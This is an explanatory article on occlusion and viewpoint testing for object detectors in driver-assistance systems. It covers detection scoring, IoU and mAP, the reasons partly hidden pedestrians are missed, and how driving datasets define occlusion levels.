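# Occlusion Tests and Viewpoint Tests for Object Detectors in Driving

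## What does an object detector do, and what do occlusion and viewpoint mean?

An object detector is a model, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label and a confidence score. Driver-assistance and automated-driving systems run detectors on camera images to locate pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. A detector can miss an object that is occluded, meaning partly hidden by something else, or seen from an unfamiliar angle. Saleh, Szénási and Vámossy (2021), in *Occlusion Handling in Generic Object Detection*, reviewed earlier work on occlusion and called detecting occluded objects an open problem. In an occlusion test, engineers hide a growing share of a chosen object, the target, and record when detection fails. In a viewpoint test, they move the camera or turn the target and record the effect on detection.

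### From image to boxes

A camera behind a windscreen captures a frame of a street with a van standing at the kerb. Two pedestrians walk in full view, a third steps out from behind the van, and a fourth is a small figure far down the road. The detector receives the frame as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values.

The first part of the network, the backbone, converts this grid into features. It consists largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and compute how strongly each patch matches each filter. Early layers detect edges and colour changes, and later layers combine these into larger patterns such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The neck then merges coarse and fine features, and the head converts the result into boxes and class scores. The head does this at several resolutions, which helps the network detect objects of very different sizes. *Towards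 Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) describes a fruit detector this way. Its model belongs to YOLO26, a general-purpose family that *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents as the latest of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors.

YOLO models are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes for the whole image in one pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies and refines each region, which takes longer.

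Neighbouring positions in the grid usually produce several boxes for the same pedestrian. Most detectors remove the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. YOLO26 can skip this step. During training it has two heads, one that learns from many boxes per object and one that learns to output a single box per object. By default, only the second runs after training.

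The confidence score has a definite meaning in the original YOLO of 2016. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it as a product:

confidence = P(class, given an object) × P(object) × overlap of the predicted box with the true box

On the road, there is no true box to measure the overlap against, so the network estimates this product as it learned to do in training. Because the product includes the overlap, a score of 0.8 does not simply mean an 80% chance that a pedestrian is there.

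Finally, the software discards every box whose score is below the detection threshold. Suppose the box around the pedestrian behind the van scores 0.40. At a threshold of 0.5, the software discards that box, and the rest of the driving system receives no sign of the pedestrian. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the box, but probably also more boxes around things that are not pedestrians.

### Matching boxes and counting misses

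Evaluators grade a detector by comparing its predicted boxes with true boxes, which human annotators usually draw. They usually decide whether two boxes match using intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian behind the van is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 40 × 100 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000/6,000, or about 0.67. The prediction counts as correct under the common requirement of at least 0.5.

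This true box is a full-extent box, which means it includes the legs hidden behind the van. A detector that drew a tight box around only the visible top 45 pixels would reach an IoU of 0.45 and fail, even though it had located the pedestrian.

*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the evaluation procedure for COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Evaluators take the predicted boxes in order of score and try to match each to a true box of the same class that is not yet matched. A matched prediction is a true positive, an unmatched prediction is a false positive, and an unmatched true box is a false negative, or miss. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains that plain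 accuracy is not useful here because nobody labels the regions without an object, so there are no true negatives to count.

Here is a possible output for the four pedestrians in the frame, with a required IoU of 0.5:

| Score | What the box surrounds | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | First pedestrian | 0.88 | True positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
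| 0.81 | Second pedestrian | 0.82 | True positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.64 | A post box | 0 | False positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.40 | Pedestrian behind the van | 0.67 | True positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.22 | First pedestrian again | 0.55 | False positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

At a detection threshold of 0.5, only the first three rows are kept, and recall is 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 0.75. Recall cannot reach 1 at any threshold because the detector produced no box for the distant pedestrian.

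Average precision summarizes the table as one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Evaluators first smooth the curve by replacing the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or beyond. In the example, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that, so the area is 0.50 + 0.19, or 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) distinguishes two common versions, mAP@50, which requires an IoU of 0.5, and mAP@50:95, which averages the results for ten requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. The stricter version lowers the score for the boxes above to 0.45. The pedestrian behind the van drops out once the requirement reaches 0.70, and no box passes at 0.90. On COCO, where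 authors usually give mAP@50:95 as a percentage, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5.

For a test of a single target, recall at a stated threshold is a more direct measure than mAP. mAP covers all detection thresholds, but a car uses only one, and a reader cannot tell from mAP which pedestrian the detector missed.

### Partial occlusion, truncation, self-occlusion and sensor blockage

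Partial occlusion occurs when another object, the occluder, stands between the camera and the target and hides part of it. The occlusion level is the percentage of the target that is hidden, although researchers measure it in several competing ways. Saleh and colleagues separate occlusion by an object of the same type, as when one pedestrian hides part of another in a crowd at a crossing, from occlusion by something else, as when the van hides part of the pedestrian. In both cases, the image shows the occluder where the hidden part of the target would be.

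Truncation means that part of the target lies outside the image. When a bus draws level with the car, the front camera may capture only the last two metres of the bus. No other object hides the bus, but the missing part has no pixels.

In self-occlusion, one part of an object hides another part of it. A camera behind a saloon car records the boot and the rear lights, while the bodywork hides the headlights. Every solid object hides its far side this way, so self-occlusion occurs even when people would call the object fully visible. The viewpoint determines which parts are hidden.

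Sensor blockage is dirt, water or damage on the sensor that hides part of the scene. A splash of mud on the lens covers a fixed region of the image and affects whatever passes behind that region until someone cleans it off. The field uses the word "occlusion" loosely. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a set of driving clips with artificial camera damage, uses "lens occlusion" for water droplets or debris. This is sensor blockage, so a detector's result on these clips should not be treated as a result on half-hidden pedestrians.

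The cases can coincide. A taxi at the edge of the frame, behind a cyclist, can suffer truncation, occlusion and self-occlusion at once.

### Viewpoint

The viewpoint is the position and orientation of the camera relative to the target. Four quantities describe most of it. Azimuth is the angle around the target's vertical axis, so if the front of a car is at 0°, its side is at 90° and its rear is at 180°. Elevation is the camera's angle above the horizontal plane through the target. Distance is how far the camera is from the target. Roll is the camera's rotation about the line between them, which tilts the target in the image. A complete description also needs two angles for the direction the camera points, which determine where the target appears in the frame.

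Distance affects detection mainly by changing an object's size in the image. In a simple camera model, an object's height in the image equals the focal length times its real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels tall at 20 metres and 17 pixels tall at 100 metres. Very small objects also cause a problem during training. Jocher and colleagues explain that earlier YOLO models paired predictions with true boxes using a rule that could give an object no positive examples if it was smaller than the spacing of the network's finest grid. They changed the rule in YOLO26 to guarantee one.

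The viewpoint changes when the target turns or when the camera is mounted differently. A car that turns from head-on to broadside at a junction changes its azimuth by 90°, and its outline widens from about 1.8 to 4.5 metres, while the road and the buildings stay the same. Mounting the camera on a lorry instead of a saloon, for example, changes the appearance of every object in the scene at once, along with the horizon and the apparent slope of the road.

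A camera's mounting height affects its viewing angle most at close range. When an engineer raises a camera from 1.4 to 2.8 metres, its downward angle to the middle of a pedestrian 10 metres away increases from about 3° to 11°. At 50 metres, the angle increases from 0.6° to about 2°. If the engineer only tilts or rolls the camera, the picture shifts, rotates or distorts, but no new side of any object comes into view. A viewpoint test therefore has to specify whether the camera changed position or only rotated.

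### Changing one factor at a time

A robustness test measures how well a detector keeps working as conditions get worse. Ideally, the tester changes only one factor, so that any change in the output can be attributed to it. Pettersen and Zhu (2026) define robustness formally in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*. Their software adds a condition such as fog to a clean image at a strength i, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the maximum). It raises i until the detector outputs a different class or a box that no longer overlaps enough with its box for the clean image. The lowest i at which this happens is the image's first failure coefficient, and the average over all images is the detector's robustness to that condition.

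The test covered four detectors on 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, with seven kinds of weather and lighting. Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9%, and the YOLO variants averaged 43%. These are percentages of the range of the software that added the weather, and they do not convert directly into metres of visibility. The definition uses the detector's own output on the clean image as the reference, so a detector that starts wrong and stays wrong in the same way would look robust.

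Their search also tries the levels in increasing order instead of jumping to the middle, because they consider it unclear whether a detector that fails at one level will fail at every higher level. For example, a detector could lose a target at 40% fog and detect it again at 50%.

In an occlusion sweep, as in the fog sweep, the tester raises the occlusion level in steps and holds everything else as constant as possible. A viewpoint test changes an angle, a distance or a camera position, in steps or by search. Neither test can hold everything else perfectly constant. For example, a grey patch over a pedestrian's legs hides the legs but also introduces new edges and an unnatural surface. Testers can separate these effects with a control condition that keeps a side effect of the manipulation but removes the manipulation itself, such as the same patch pasted next to the pedestrian.

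Broad image-corruption benchmarks serve another purpose. They apply many kinds of damage at a few fixed levels and report an average. The best-known example for detectors, now mainly of historical interest, is *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019). It applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five severities to three datasets, then averaged the score over all 75 combinations and divided it by the score on clean images. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean performance on the fairly simple photographs in PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on the street scenes in Cityscapes, which contain many small objects.

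Measuring robustness as a ratio instead of a difference affects how detectors rank. On COCO, the basic Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2, and Hybrid Task Cascade, the strongest detector in the comparison, fell from 50.6 to 32.7. Both lost about 18 points, but Faster R-CNN kept 50% of its score while Hybrid Task Cascade kept 65%. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) defines robustness as the difference between the clean and distorted scores, and by that definition the two detectors would be about equally robust.

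Newer detectors still lose accuracy under such damage. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that mAP falls steadily as severity rises for four more recent models, including YOLO11. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) still uses the COCO part of the 2019 benchmark. It found that the accuracy of YOLO-World, a detector that takes its classes from text, dropped almost to zero under the heaviest noise.

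A current successor is COCO-Degradation, which combines 59 existing image-damage operators at five levels each. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) introduces it and measures how much each level alters the image. The measurements show that the level numbers are unreliable as a common scale. At level 3, two operators named "Gaussian Blur" differ by a factor of 2.5 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference (0.402 against 0.161). For lens obstruction, level 5 alters the image slightly less than level 4.

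COCO-Degradation has an "Occlusion/Obstruction" category with three operators. One is the lens obstruction just mentioned, which is sensor blockage. The other two alter patches of the image regardless of where the labelled objects are. Becker and colleagues measured no change from either at any of the five levels, which they say means that either the operator did almost nothing or the measures could not detect its effect.

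## Why do detectors miss partly hidden objects?

When a van hides a pedestrian's legs, the detector loses part of the evidence for a pedestrian and picks up evidence of a van in the same place. The pedestrian's score may then fall below the detection threshold. Even if the network outputs a good box, non-maximum suppression can delete it, or the evaluation can reject it for not matching the true box.

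### Missing features and mixed features

The head of the network scores a possible pedestrian using the features in and around its region of the image. If a pair of legs was strong evidence for "pedestrian" during training, hiding the legs lowers the score, even when the rest of the pedestrian is in clear view.

The van also alters features at positions where the pedestrian is visible. Each value in a feature map depends on a patch of the image, its receptive field, which grows from layer to layer. In a late layer, a patch centred on the pedestrian's chest can include the van's bonnet and windscreen. Saleh and colleagues describe this as contamination during feature extraction and cite TDAPNet, a 2019 network that tries to filter out the contaminated features.

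An experiment in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) roughly separates the effect of hiding a vehicle's features from the effect of adding the occluder's. It tests image classifiers on photographs of vehicles partly covered by white boxes, random noise, textured boxes or cut-out natural objects. A white box removes some of the vehicle's features and adds little except its edges, while a cut-out object removes a similar share and adds realistic features. VGG-16, a 2014 classifier trained only on unoccluded vehicles, classified 99.2% of unoccluded vehicles correctly. With 40–60% of the vehicle hidden, its accuracy was 92.0% for white boxes but only 79.6% for natural objects. This suggests that the missing features lowered accuracy by about 7 points and the occluder's features lowered it by another 12. Two newer classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, had gaps of about 18 points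 between white boxes and natural objects.

The balance changes when 60–80% of the vehicle is hidden. VGG-16's accuracy fell to 67.9% with white boxes and 62.2% with natural objects, so missing features explain most of that loss. This split is approximate because white boxes and irregular objects can cover different parts of a vehicle. The classifiers also received images cropped around the vehicle, so they did not have to find it first.

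### Networks that represent the occluder

The same paper tests CompositionalNets, which try to keep the features of the target and the occluder apart. A CompositionalNet takes the feature layers of a standard classifier and replaces the final layers with a model of the object as parts in a spatial arrangement. At each position i in the feature map, it computes how well the object model explains the feature (Eᵢ) and how well an occluder model explains it (Oᵢ), both on a logarithmic scale. It then adds up the better of the two:

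score = Σᵢ max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ)

When a pedestrian's legs are hidden, the features at that position match the object model badly and would greatly lower the score in an ordinary sum. The network instead uses an occluder model there, which limits the penalty, so the visible head and shoulders count for more. The network learns five occluder models from images that contain no target, and it keeps several object models per class for different viewpoints.

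Like VGG-16, the CompositionalNets were trained only on unoccluded vehicles. With 40–60% of the vehicle hidden, a version that used features from an intermediate layer of VGG-16 scored 95.8% on vehicles behind white boxes and 92.5% on those behind natural objects, which cut the gap from 12 points to 3. With 60–80% hidden, it scored 86.3% behind white boxes and 88.1% behind natural objects. A version that used a deeper layer scored 90.1% behind white boxes but only 72.8% behind natural objects.

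This difference between layers fits the mixed-features explanation. Features in the deeper layer have larger receptive fields, so more of those fields include part of the occluder. Ignoring the covered positions does not remove the occluder's effect on features at the visible positions. The test is not conclusive, because a CompositionalNet also represents the object differently. The intermediate-layer version scored 97.4% on unoccluded vehicles, slightly worse than VGG-16.

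More recent work has taken up parts of this approach. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) still cites CompositionalNets as an example of changing the detector itself to cope with occlusion. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) estimates object orientation with a method that trains on randomly covered images and rejects matches on covered pixels. In the paper's comparison, this method performed best when 20–40% of the object was hidden but fell behind others at 60–80%, although the methods differed in image resolution and training data. In *Multi-Part Object Representations via Graph Structures and Co-Part Discovery* (2025), the part-based network ECO-Net recovered partly hidden objects better than earlier methods, some of which could not separate overlapping objects. Neither of these last two systems is a driving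 detector, so their results don't show how much feature mixing affects current driving detectors.

### Scores below the detection threshold

A detector can miss a partly hidden object because several small losses multiply. The original YOLO's confidence score is the product of three factors (class, object and overlap). Suppose these are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 for a fully visible pedestrian, which gives a score of 0.81. If a van hides part of the pedestrian and lowers the factors to 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70, the score falls to 0.39. A threshold of 0.5 then removes the box, although each factor is still fairly high.

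A lower threshold would recover this pedestrian, but it does not solve the problem in general. In *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested Faster R-CNN on vehicles from COCO with the threshold set to zero, grading only the most confident box for the target in each image. Average precision still fell from 81.7 in the least occluded group to 24.6 in the most occluded one. So in most of the heavily occluded images, the most confident box had the wrong class or position, which no threshold could have fixed, although a correct box may have ranked lower.

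### Too few heavily occluded examples

Detectors learn to recognize partly hidden cars from pictures of them, and general photo collections contain few such pictures. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* draws a test set from COCO that has 2,036 vehicle images with nothing hidden, 768 with 20–40% hidden, 306 with 40–60% and only 73 with 60–80%. Wang and colleagues had to combine COCO's training and validation images to find enough heavily occluded vehicles.

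Partly hidden objects are common in street scenes. In *Occlusion Patterns for Object Class Detection*, Pepik, Stark and colleagues counted 28,521 labelled cars and 4,445 pedestrians in KITTI, a set of images recorded from a moving car. Other objects partly hid 53.4% of the cars, most commonly by around 60%, and 40.6% of the pedestrians. For cars in traffic, training examples of partly hidden objects therefore probably lack variety more than number. A car behind a lamp post looks different from the same car behind a hedge, and Saleh and colleagues consider it impossible to collect every such combination.

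Missing labels make the problem worse. Pepik and colleagues found that roughly the first 70 false positives of their best detector were real, partly hidden cars that nobody had labelled. Training normally treats unlabelled regions as background, so missing labels like these make a detector more likely to reject occluded cars.

Pepik and colleagues extended the deformable part model, a method from before neural detectors that matches a template of the whole object and smaller templates of its parts. They grouped the occluded cars in KITTI into recurring patterns, such as a car behind another in a row of parked cars, and trained a separate template for each pattern. This raised average precision from 26.3 to 39.2 for cars that were 40–60% hidden and from 4.7 to 26.2 for cars that were 60–80% hidden, but lowered it from 77.2 to 71.9 for cars that were at most 20% hidden.

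Artificial occlusion can also make up for a lack of occluded training examples. In the most occluded COCO group, Wang and colleagues raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 24.6 to 33.3 by blanking out squares in the training images, and to 45.6 by pasting objects over the vehicles. A CompositionalNet reached 59.6 without training on any occluded images. The lack of occluded examples therefore explains a large part of Faster R-CNN's weakness, but probably not all of it.

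The evidence on classifiers is less clear. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) reported in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* that standard networks were not robust even after training on many artificially occluded images. But in the later, longer 2020 work above, which has the same main title, such training raised ResNeXt's accuracy on the most heavily occluded COCO vehicles from 73.9% to 89.0%. The best CompositionalNet scored 91.8%, a difference of two images out of 73.

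### When a box around the visible part counts as a miss

A detector can also recognize the pedestrian and still fail the evaluation, for example if it boxes only the visible 45% when the true box covers the pedestrian's full extent. The IoU of an exact box around the visible part equals the visible fraction of the full-extent box, so a 0.5 threshold rejects it once more than half is hidden. KITTI's proposed threshold of 0.7 is stricter and rejects it once more than 30% is hidden. Pepik and colleagues used 0.5 because many of KITTI's annotated boxes were too loose for the stricter threshold.

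To pass, the detector has to extend its box over the van and estimate where the feet would be. Two-stage detectors have trouble with this from the first stage. According to *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes there "mostly cover the visible part of the object only".

Wang and colleagues replaced the two stages of Faster R-CNN one at a time and tested the results on vehicles with 60–80% of their area and 40–60% of their surroundings covered. The original detector reached an average precision of 27.0. Replacing its classifier with a CompositionalNet raised this to 46.9, and also replacing its box proposals with a method in which the visible parts vote for the object's centre and two opposite corners raised it to 59.8. Both recognition and box placement therefore contribute to the misses. The second gain is partly due to the CompositionalNet,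 which needs the object to be centred in its box. With Faster R-CNN's proposals, the CompositionalNet reached only 74.2 on unoccluded vehicles, compared with 98.0 for the original Faster R-CNN.

On the road, a box around the visible part still indicates that a pedestrian is there, so this kind of miss is less serious than no detection. But a system that estimates distance from the lower edge of the box would place this pedestrian too far away, because the edge is at the waist instead of the feet.

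### Non-maximum suppression in crowds

Non-maximum suppression cannot directly distinguish a duplicate box from a box around a second person. Suppose two people of the same height stand at almost the same distance from the camera. Each has a box 0.5 metres wide, and one box is 0.15 metres to the side of the other. The boxes share a width of 0.35 metres and together cover 0.65 metres, so their IoU is 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. A rule that deletes one of any two boxes with an IoU above 0.5 removes one person's box, even if the detector found both people.

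For equal boxes of width w whose positions differ by d, the IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). If the detector discards one of any two boxes with an IoU above 0.5, it keeps both only when d is at least a third of w, which here is about 17 centimetres. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would reduce this minimum distance to about 9 centimetres but also leave more duplicate boxes around people standing alone.

In this example, the person in front covers 70% of the other person's box. If the detector boxes only the visible strip, that box survives suppression but has an IoU of 0.30 with the true box and counts as a miss. If the detector correctly estimates the person's full extent, suppression deletes the box. The pedestrian behind the van avoids this deletion because detectors usually apply suppression separately to each class.

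Pepik and colleagues had a related problem when they trained detectors on pairs of cars, each consisting of an occluder and a target. The results were very sensitive to the suppression scheme. The better of the two pair detectors reached an average precision of 53.7 on all cars, compared with 62.8 for the ordinary part model. The researchers also blamed the many rows of parked cars in which the occluder was itself partly hidden.

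Some newer detectors, including the DETR family and YOLO26 with its default head, skip this step, so no fixed overlap rule can delete the second person's box. DETR, short for "detection transformer", dates from 2020. A DETR model outputs a fixed number of candidate boxes. During training, an algorithm pairs each true box with exactly one candidate, and the network learns to label the remaining candidates "no object".

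Even without a separate step for removing duplicate boxes, the network must learn from crowded training images whether two nearly identical boxes mark two people or the same person twice. Removing that step also does not restore the hidden features, separate them from the occluder's, or raise a low score above the threshold.

### When the scene helps and when it misleads

A target's surroundings can make up for some of the missing evidence. A few visible pixels of clothing are more likely to belong to a pedestrian if they are beside a crossing than if they are in the middle of a hedge. But a detector may react to the crossing alone. Wang and colleagues give the example of aeroplanes, which usually appear against blue sky in training photographs. If an engineer lowers the detection threshold to catch heavily occluded objects, blue sky can be enough to trigger a false detection of an aeroplane.

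The context-aware CompositionalNet makes the influence of an object's surroundings adjustable. It learns separate models of the object and its surroundings and combines them using a weight ω. At ω = 0 the surroundings have no effect, and at 0.5 they count as much as the object. On unoccluded COCO vehicles, average precision was 89.4 at ω = 0, 86.8 at 0.2 and 81.6 at 0.5. When 60–80% of the vehicle was hidden, the values were 54.4, 59.6 and 40.4. A little context therefore helped when most of the vehicle was hidden, but a weight of 0.5 lowered precision at both occlusion levels.

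Hiding the surroundings also makes an ordinary detector less accurate. When 60–80% of the vehicle was hidden, Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 46.3 to 27.0 as the hidden share of the surroundings rose from 0–20% to 40–60%. Lost context may explain some of this drop. Larger occluders also add more features to the image, and Wang and colleagues found that occluders cause errors in the region proposals.

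King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, tested two ways of adding context to YOLOv3, a detector from 2018. They used 750 partly hidden groceries in 500 images and a subset of a litter collection. A separate network first classified the scene, for example as a cupboard, counter or refrigerator. In the first method, the system then chose a detector trained only on that kind of scene. In the second, it multiplied YOLOv3's score for each possible class by the share of that class among the objects in such scenes. The table gives overall recall on occluded objects:

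| Objects and training images | YOLOv3 alone | Scores adjusted by scene | Separate detector per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, occluded | 70.3% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Groceries, unoccluded | 51.1% | 57.4% | Not tested |
| Groceries, both | 79.2% | 81.1% | Not tested |
| Litter | 29.7% | 28.6% | 37.9% |

Adjusting the scores helped most when the detector had never trained on occluded groceries. On litter it did slightly worse than YOLOv3 alone, probably because the scene there is little help in identifying the object. Plastic bags make up 25% to 32% of the objects on pavement, vegetation and sand, while soy milk cartons appear only in the refrigerator. Adding context also changed the remaining errors, and both methods tended to mistake an object for another from the same scene.

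The score adjustment is dangerous for driving. If a class never appears in a type of scene during training, its share for that scene is zero, and the multiplication removes every detection of it there. A system with this adjustment could not report a pedestrian on a motorway if its training images showed no pedestrians on motorways.

The CompositionalNet results may not extend to crowded scenes. King and colleagues trained a context-aware CompositionalNet on the unoccluded groceries, and its recall on the occluded ones was only 8.9%, compared with 51.1% for YOLOv3. They think it did poorly because its original tests mostly involved single objects, while the groceries were in crowded scenes. Busy streets may cause similar difficulty.

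### Overlapping objects in noisy images

One recent result seems to contradict much of this evidence. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) studied six families of detectors that take their classes from text, using COCO images degraded with pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. It reports that overlap between objects "has hardly any impact on robustness".

They define robustness as the score on noisy images divided by the score on clean ones, which explains most of the apparent conflict. If noise lowers mAP from 60 to 30 in images without overlap and from 40 to 20 in images with heavy overlap, robustness is 0.5 in both cases, although the detector does much worse on overlapping objects. The finding therefore means that noise does not cause a larger relative loss when objects overlap, but occlusion can still make detection worse.

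Their measure of overlap also poorly indicates how much of any target is hidden. For each image, they add up the IoU of every pair of overlapping boxes and divide by the number of boxes involved. A child almost completely hidden behind a lorry would add very little to this figure, because a small box and a large one always have a low IoU.

The number of objects had a clearer effect. Robustness began to fall when an image contained more than three objects and levelled off at around ten. In heavily pixelated images with many objects, the models sometimes drew one large box around a whole group. People in a crowd can therefore be lost before any suppression step, because the network never predicts separate boxes for them.

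## How is the degree of occlusion measured?

Researchers usually measure occlusion by comparing two boxes, counting pixels, estimating how much of the body's surface is hidden, or asking a person to choose a category. These methods can give quite different results for the same pedestrian, so a benchmark that groups pedestrians by occlusion level may put that pedestrian in a different group depending on the method.

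| Basis | Occlusion level |
|---|---|
| Boxes | 1 − (area of the box around the visible part ÷ area of the full-extent box) |
| Pixels | 1 − (visible pixels of the target ÷ pixels it would have with nothing in front of it) |
| Body surface | Sum of the surface shares of the hidden body parts |
| Annotator's judgement | A label such as "partly occluded", without a formula |

The first two formulas often appear in print without the "1 −". *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), which introduces a set of labelled pedestrians in street scenes, defines "occlusion ratio" as the visible box area divided by the full box area. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) does the same with pixels. Both ratios actually measure the visible share, so a pedestrian in full view would score 1.

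### Boxes and pixels

For each pedestrian in CityPersons, an annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, guessing the position of any hidden end. Software turns the line into a full-extent box with a width of 0.41 times its height. The visible box is the tightest box around the person's visible pixels.

The fixed shape keeps the training boxes aligned, which lowered the miss rate of Zhang and colleagues' detector by about 6 points. But it distorts the occlusion level, because many pedestrians are narrower than the box. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) drew tight boxes around pedestrians in 31 European cities for *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* and reported a median width of 0.34 times the height. A pedestrian of that shape fills only 0.34/0.41, or 83%, of a CityPersons box, so the formula gives an occlusion level of 17% even when the pedestrian is fully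 visible.

A small error in guessing where the feet are can noticeably change the measured occlusion, because the area of a fixed-shape box grows with the square of its height. Suppose a pedestrian is 35% occluded by this measure. If the annotator makes the full-extent box 5% too tall, its area increases by 10% and the occlusion level rises to 41%.

Box measures also fail when the occluder covers the middle of the target. If a pedestrian's head is visible above a car's bonnet and the feet underneath the car, the visible box runs from head to feet and the measured occlusion level is close to zero. A pixel count would include the hidden torso and legs in the occluded area.

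Measuring occlusion by counting pixels requires the target's full outline, but an ordinary photograph does not show the hidden part. Researchers can avoid this problem by pasting something over an unobstructed object in a photograph. *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) describes how OccludedPASCAL3D+ was made this way, with occluders cut out of COCO images and pasted onto photographs of man-made objects. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* lists the dataset's three bands as 20–40% hidden (L1), 40–60% (L2) and 60–80% (L3). *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (2019) used the same limits in an earlier test on vehicles and calculated the levels from the objects' outlines.

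### The categories in driving datasets

| Dataset | How annotators determine the level | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Choose a label | 0 fully visible, 1 partly occluded, 2 largely occluded, 3 unknown |
| Caltech Pedestrian | Draw a visible box and an estimated full-extent box | Partial 1–35%, heavy 35–80%, fully occluded above 80% |
| CityPersons | Draw a head-to-feet line, from which software makes the full-extent box | Reasonable up to 35%, heavy 35–80% |
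| EuroCity Persons | Estimate the full extent and choose a range | None, low 10–40%, moderate 40–80%, strong above 80% |

Published accounts of these limits differ. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) gives the lowest EuroCity Persons category as "<40%" in a table but as 10–40% in the text. The text is right, because Braun and colleagues have a separate category for no occlusion and start "low" at 10%.

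The same paper gives 35–75% for the heavy group in CityPersons. Zhang and colleagues set only the 35% limit of the "reasonable" group, and later work extends the heavy group to 80%. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) states the range directly as 35–80% occluded, and *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) gives it as 20–65% visible. The limits for Caltech Pedestrian are those Gilroy and colleagues report.

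KITTI doesn't give occlusion percentages, so researchers have to decide how to group its labels. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) counts levels 2 and 3 as heavy occlusion, which includes pedestrians whose occlusion level is unknown. Even these coarse labels separate easy cases from hard ones. The paper's detector, YOLOv8x, missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded.

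Occlusion categories differ between datasets. A pedestrian who is 38% occluded is "heavy" under the limits of Caltech Pedestrian and CityPersons but "low" under those of EuroCity Persons. In *CrowdHuman* (2018), a collection of crowd photographs with limits at 30% and 70%, the same pedestrian would be "partial". Two detectors with the same score for heavy occlusion may therefore have been tested on pedestrians with quite different degrees of occlusion.

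The heavy occlusion groups in Caltech Pedestrian and CityPersons, and the "occluded" test group in EuroCity Persons, exclude pedestrians who are more than 80% hidden. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is more than 80% hidden at first, so scores for these groups do not measure detection at that moment.

### Estimating the hidden body surface

To measure occlusion without relying on an annotator's guess, Gilroy and colleagues adapted the rule of nines, which doctors use to estimate how much of a patient's skin is burnt. The rule divides the body into regions, most of which make up 9% of its surface or a multiple of that.

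First, a neural network finds 17 keypoints on the pedestrian: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. It gives each one a visibility score, and the software treats keypoints below a threshold as hidden. A second network, Mask R-CNN, then outlines the visible part of the pedestrian, and the software also treats keypoints outside this outline as hidden. This catches cases where the first network has estimated the position of a knee behind a car and given it a high score.

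Finally, the software groups the remaining keypoints into body parts and adds up their shares:

| Body part | Share of surface | Keypoints that must be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 9% | Nose, an eye or an ear |
| Upper torso | 18% | Both shoulders |
| Lower torso | 18% | Both hips |
| Each upper arm | 4.5% | Shoulder and elbow |
| Each lower arm | 4.5% | Elbow and wrist |
| Each upper leg | 9% | Hip and knee |
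| Each lower leg | 9% | Knee and ankle |

The shares add up to 99% because the original rule assigns the last 1% to the groin. The legs make up 36%, as in the medical version.

To test the method, Gilroy and colleagues pasted occluders onto pedestrians in 200 images and compared the method's estimates with the share of each pedestrian's pixels that the occluders hid. The estimates followed the pixel share more closely than those from the CityPersons method did. The comparison is not fully independent, because Mask R-CNN supplied both the reference pixel counts and the outline the tested method used.

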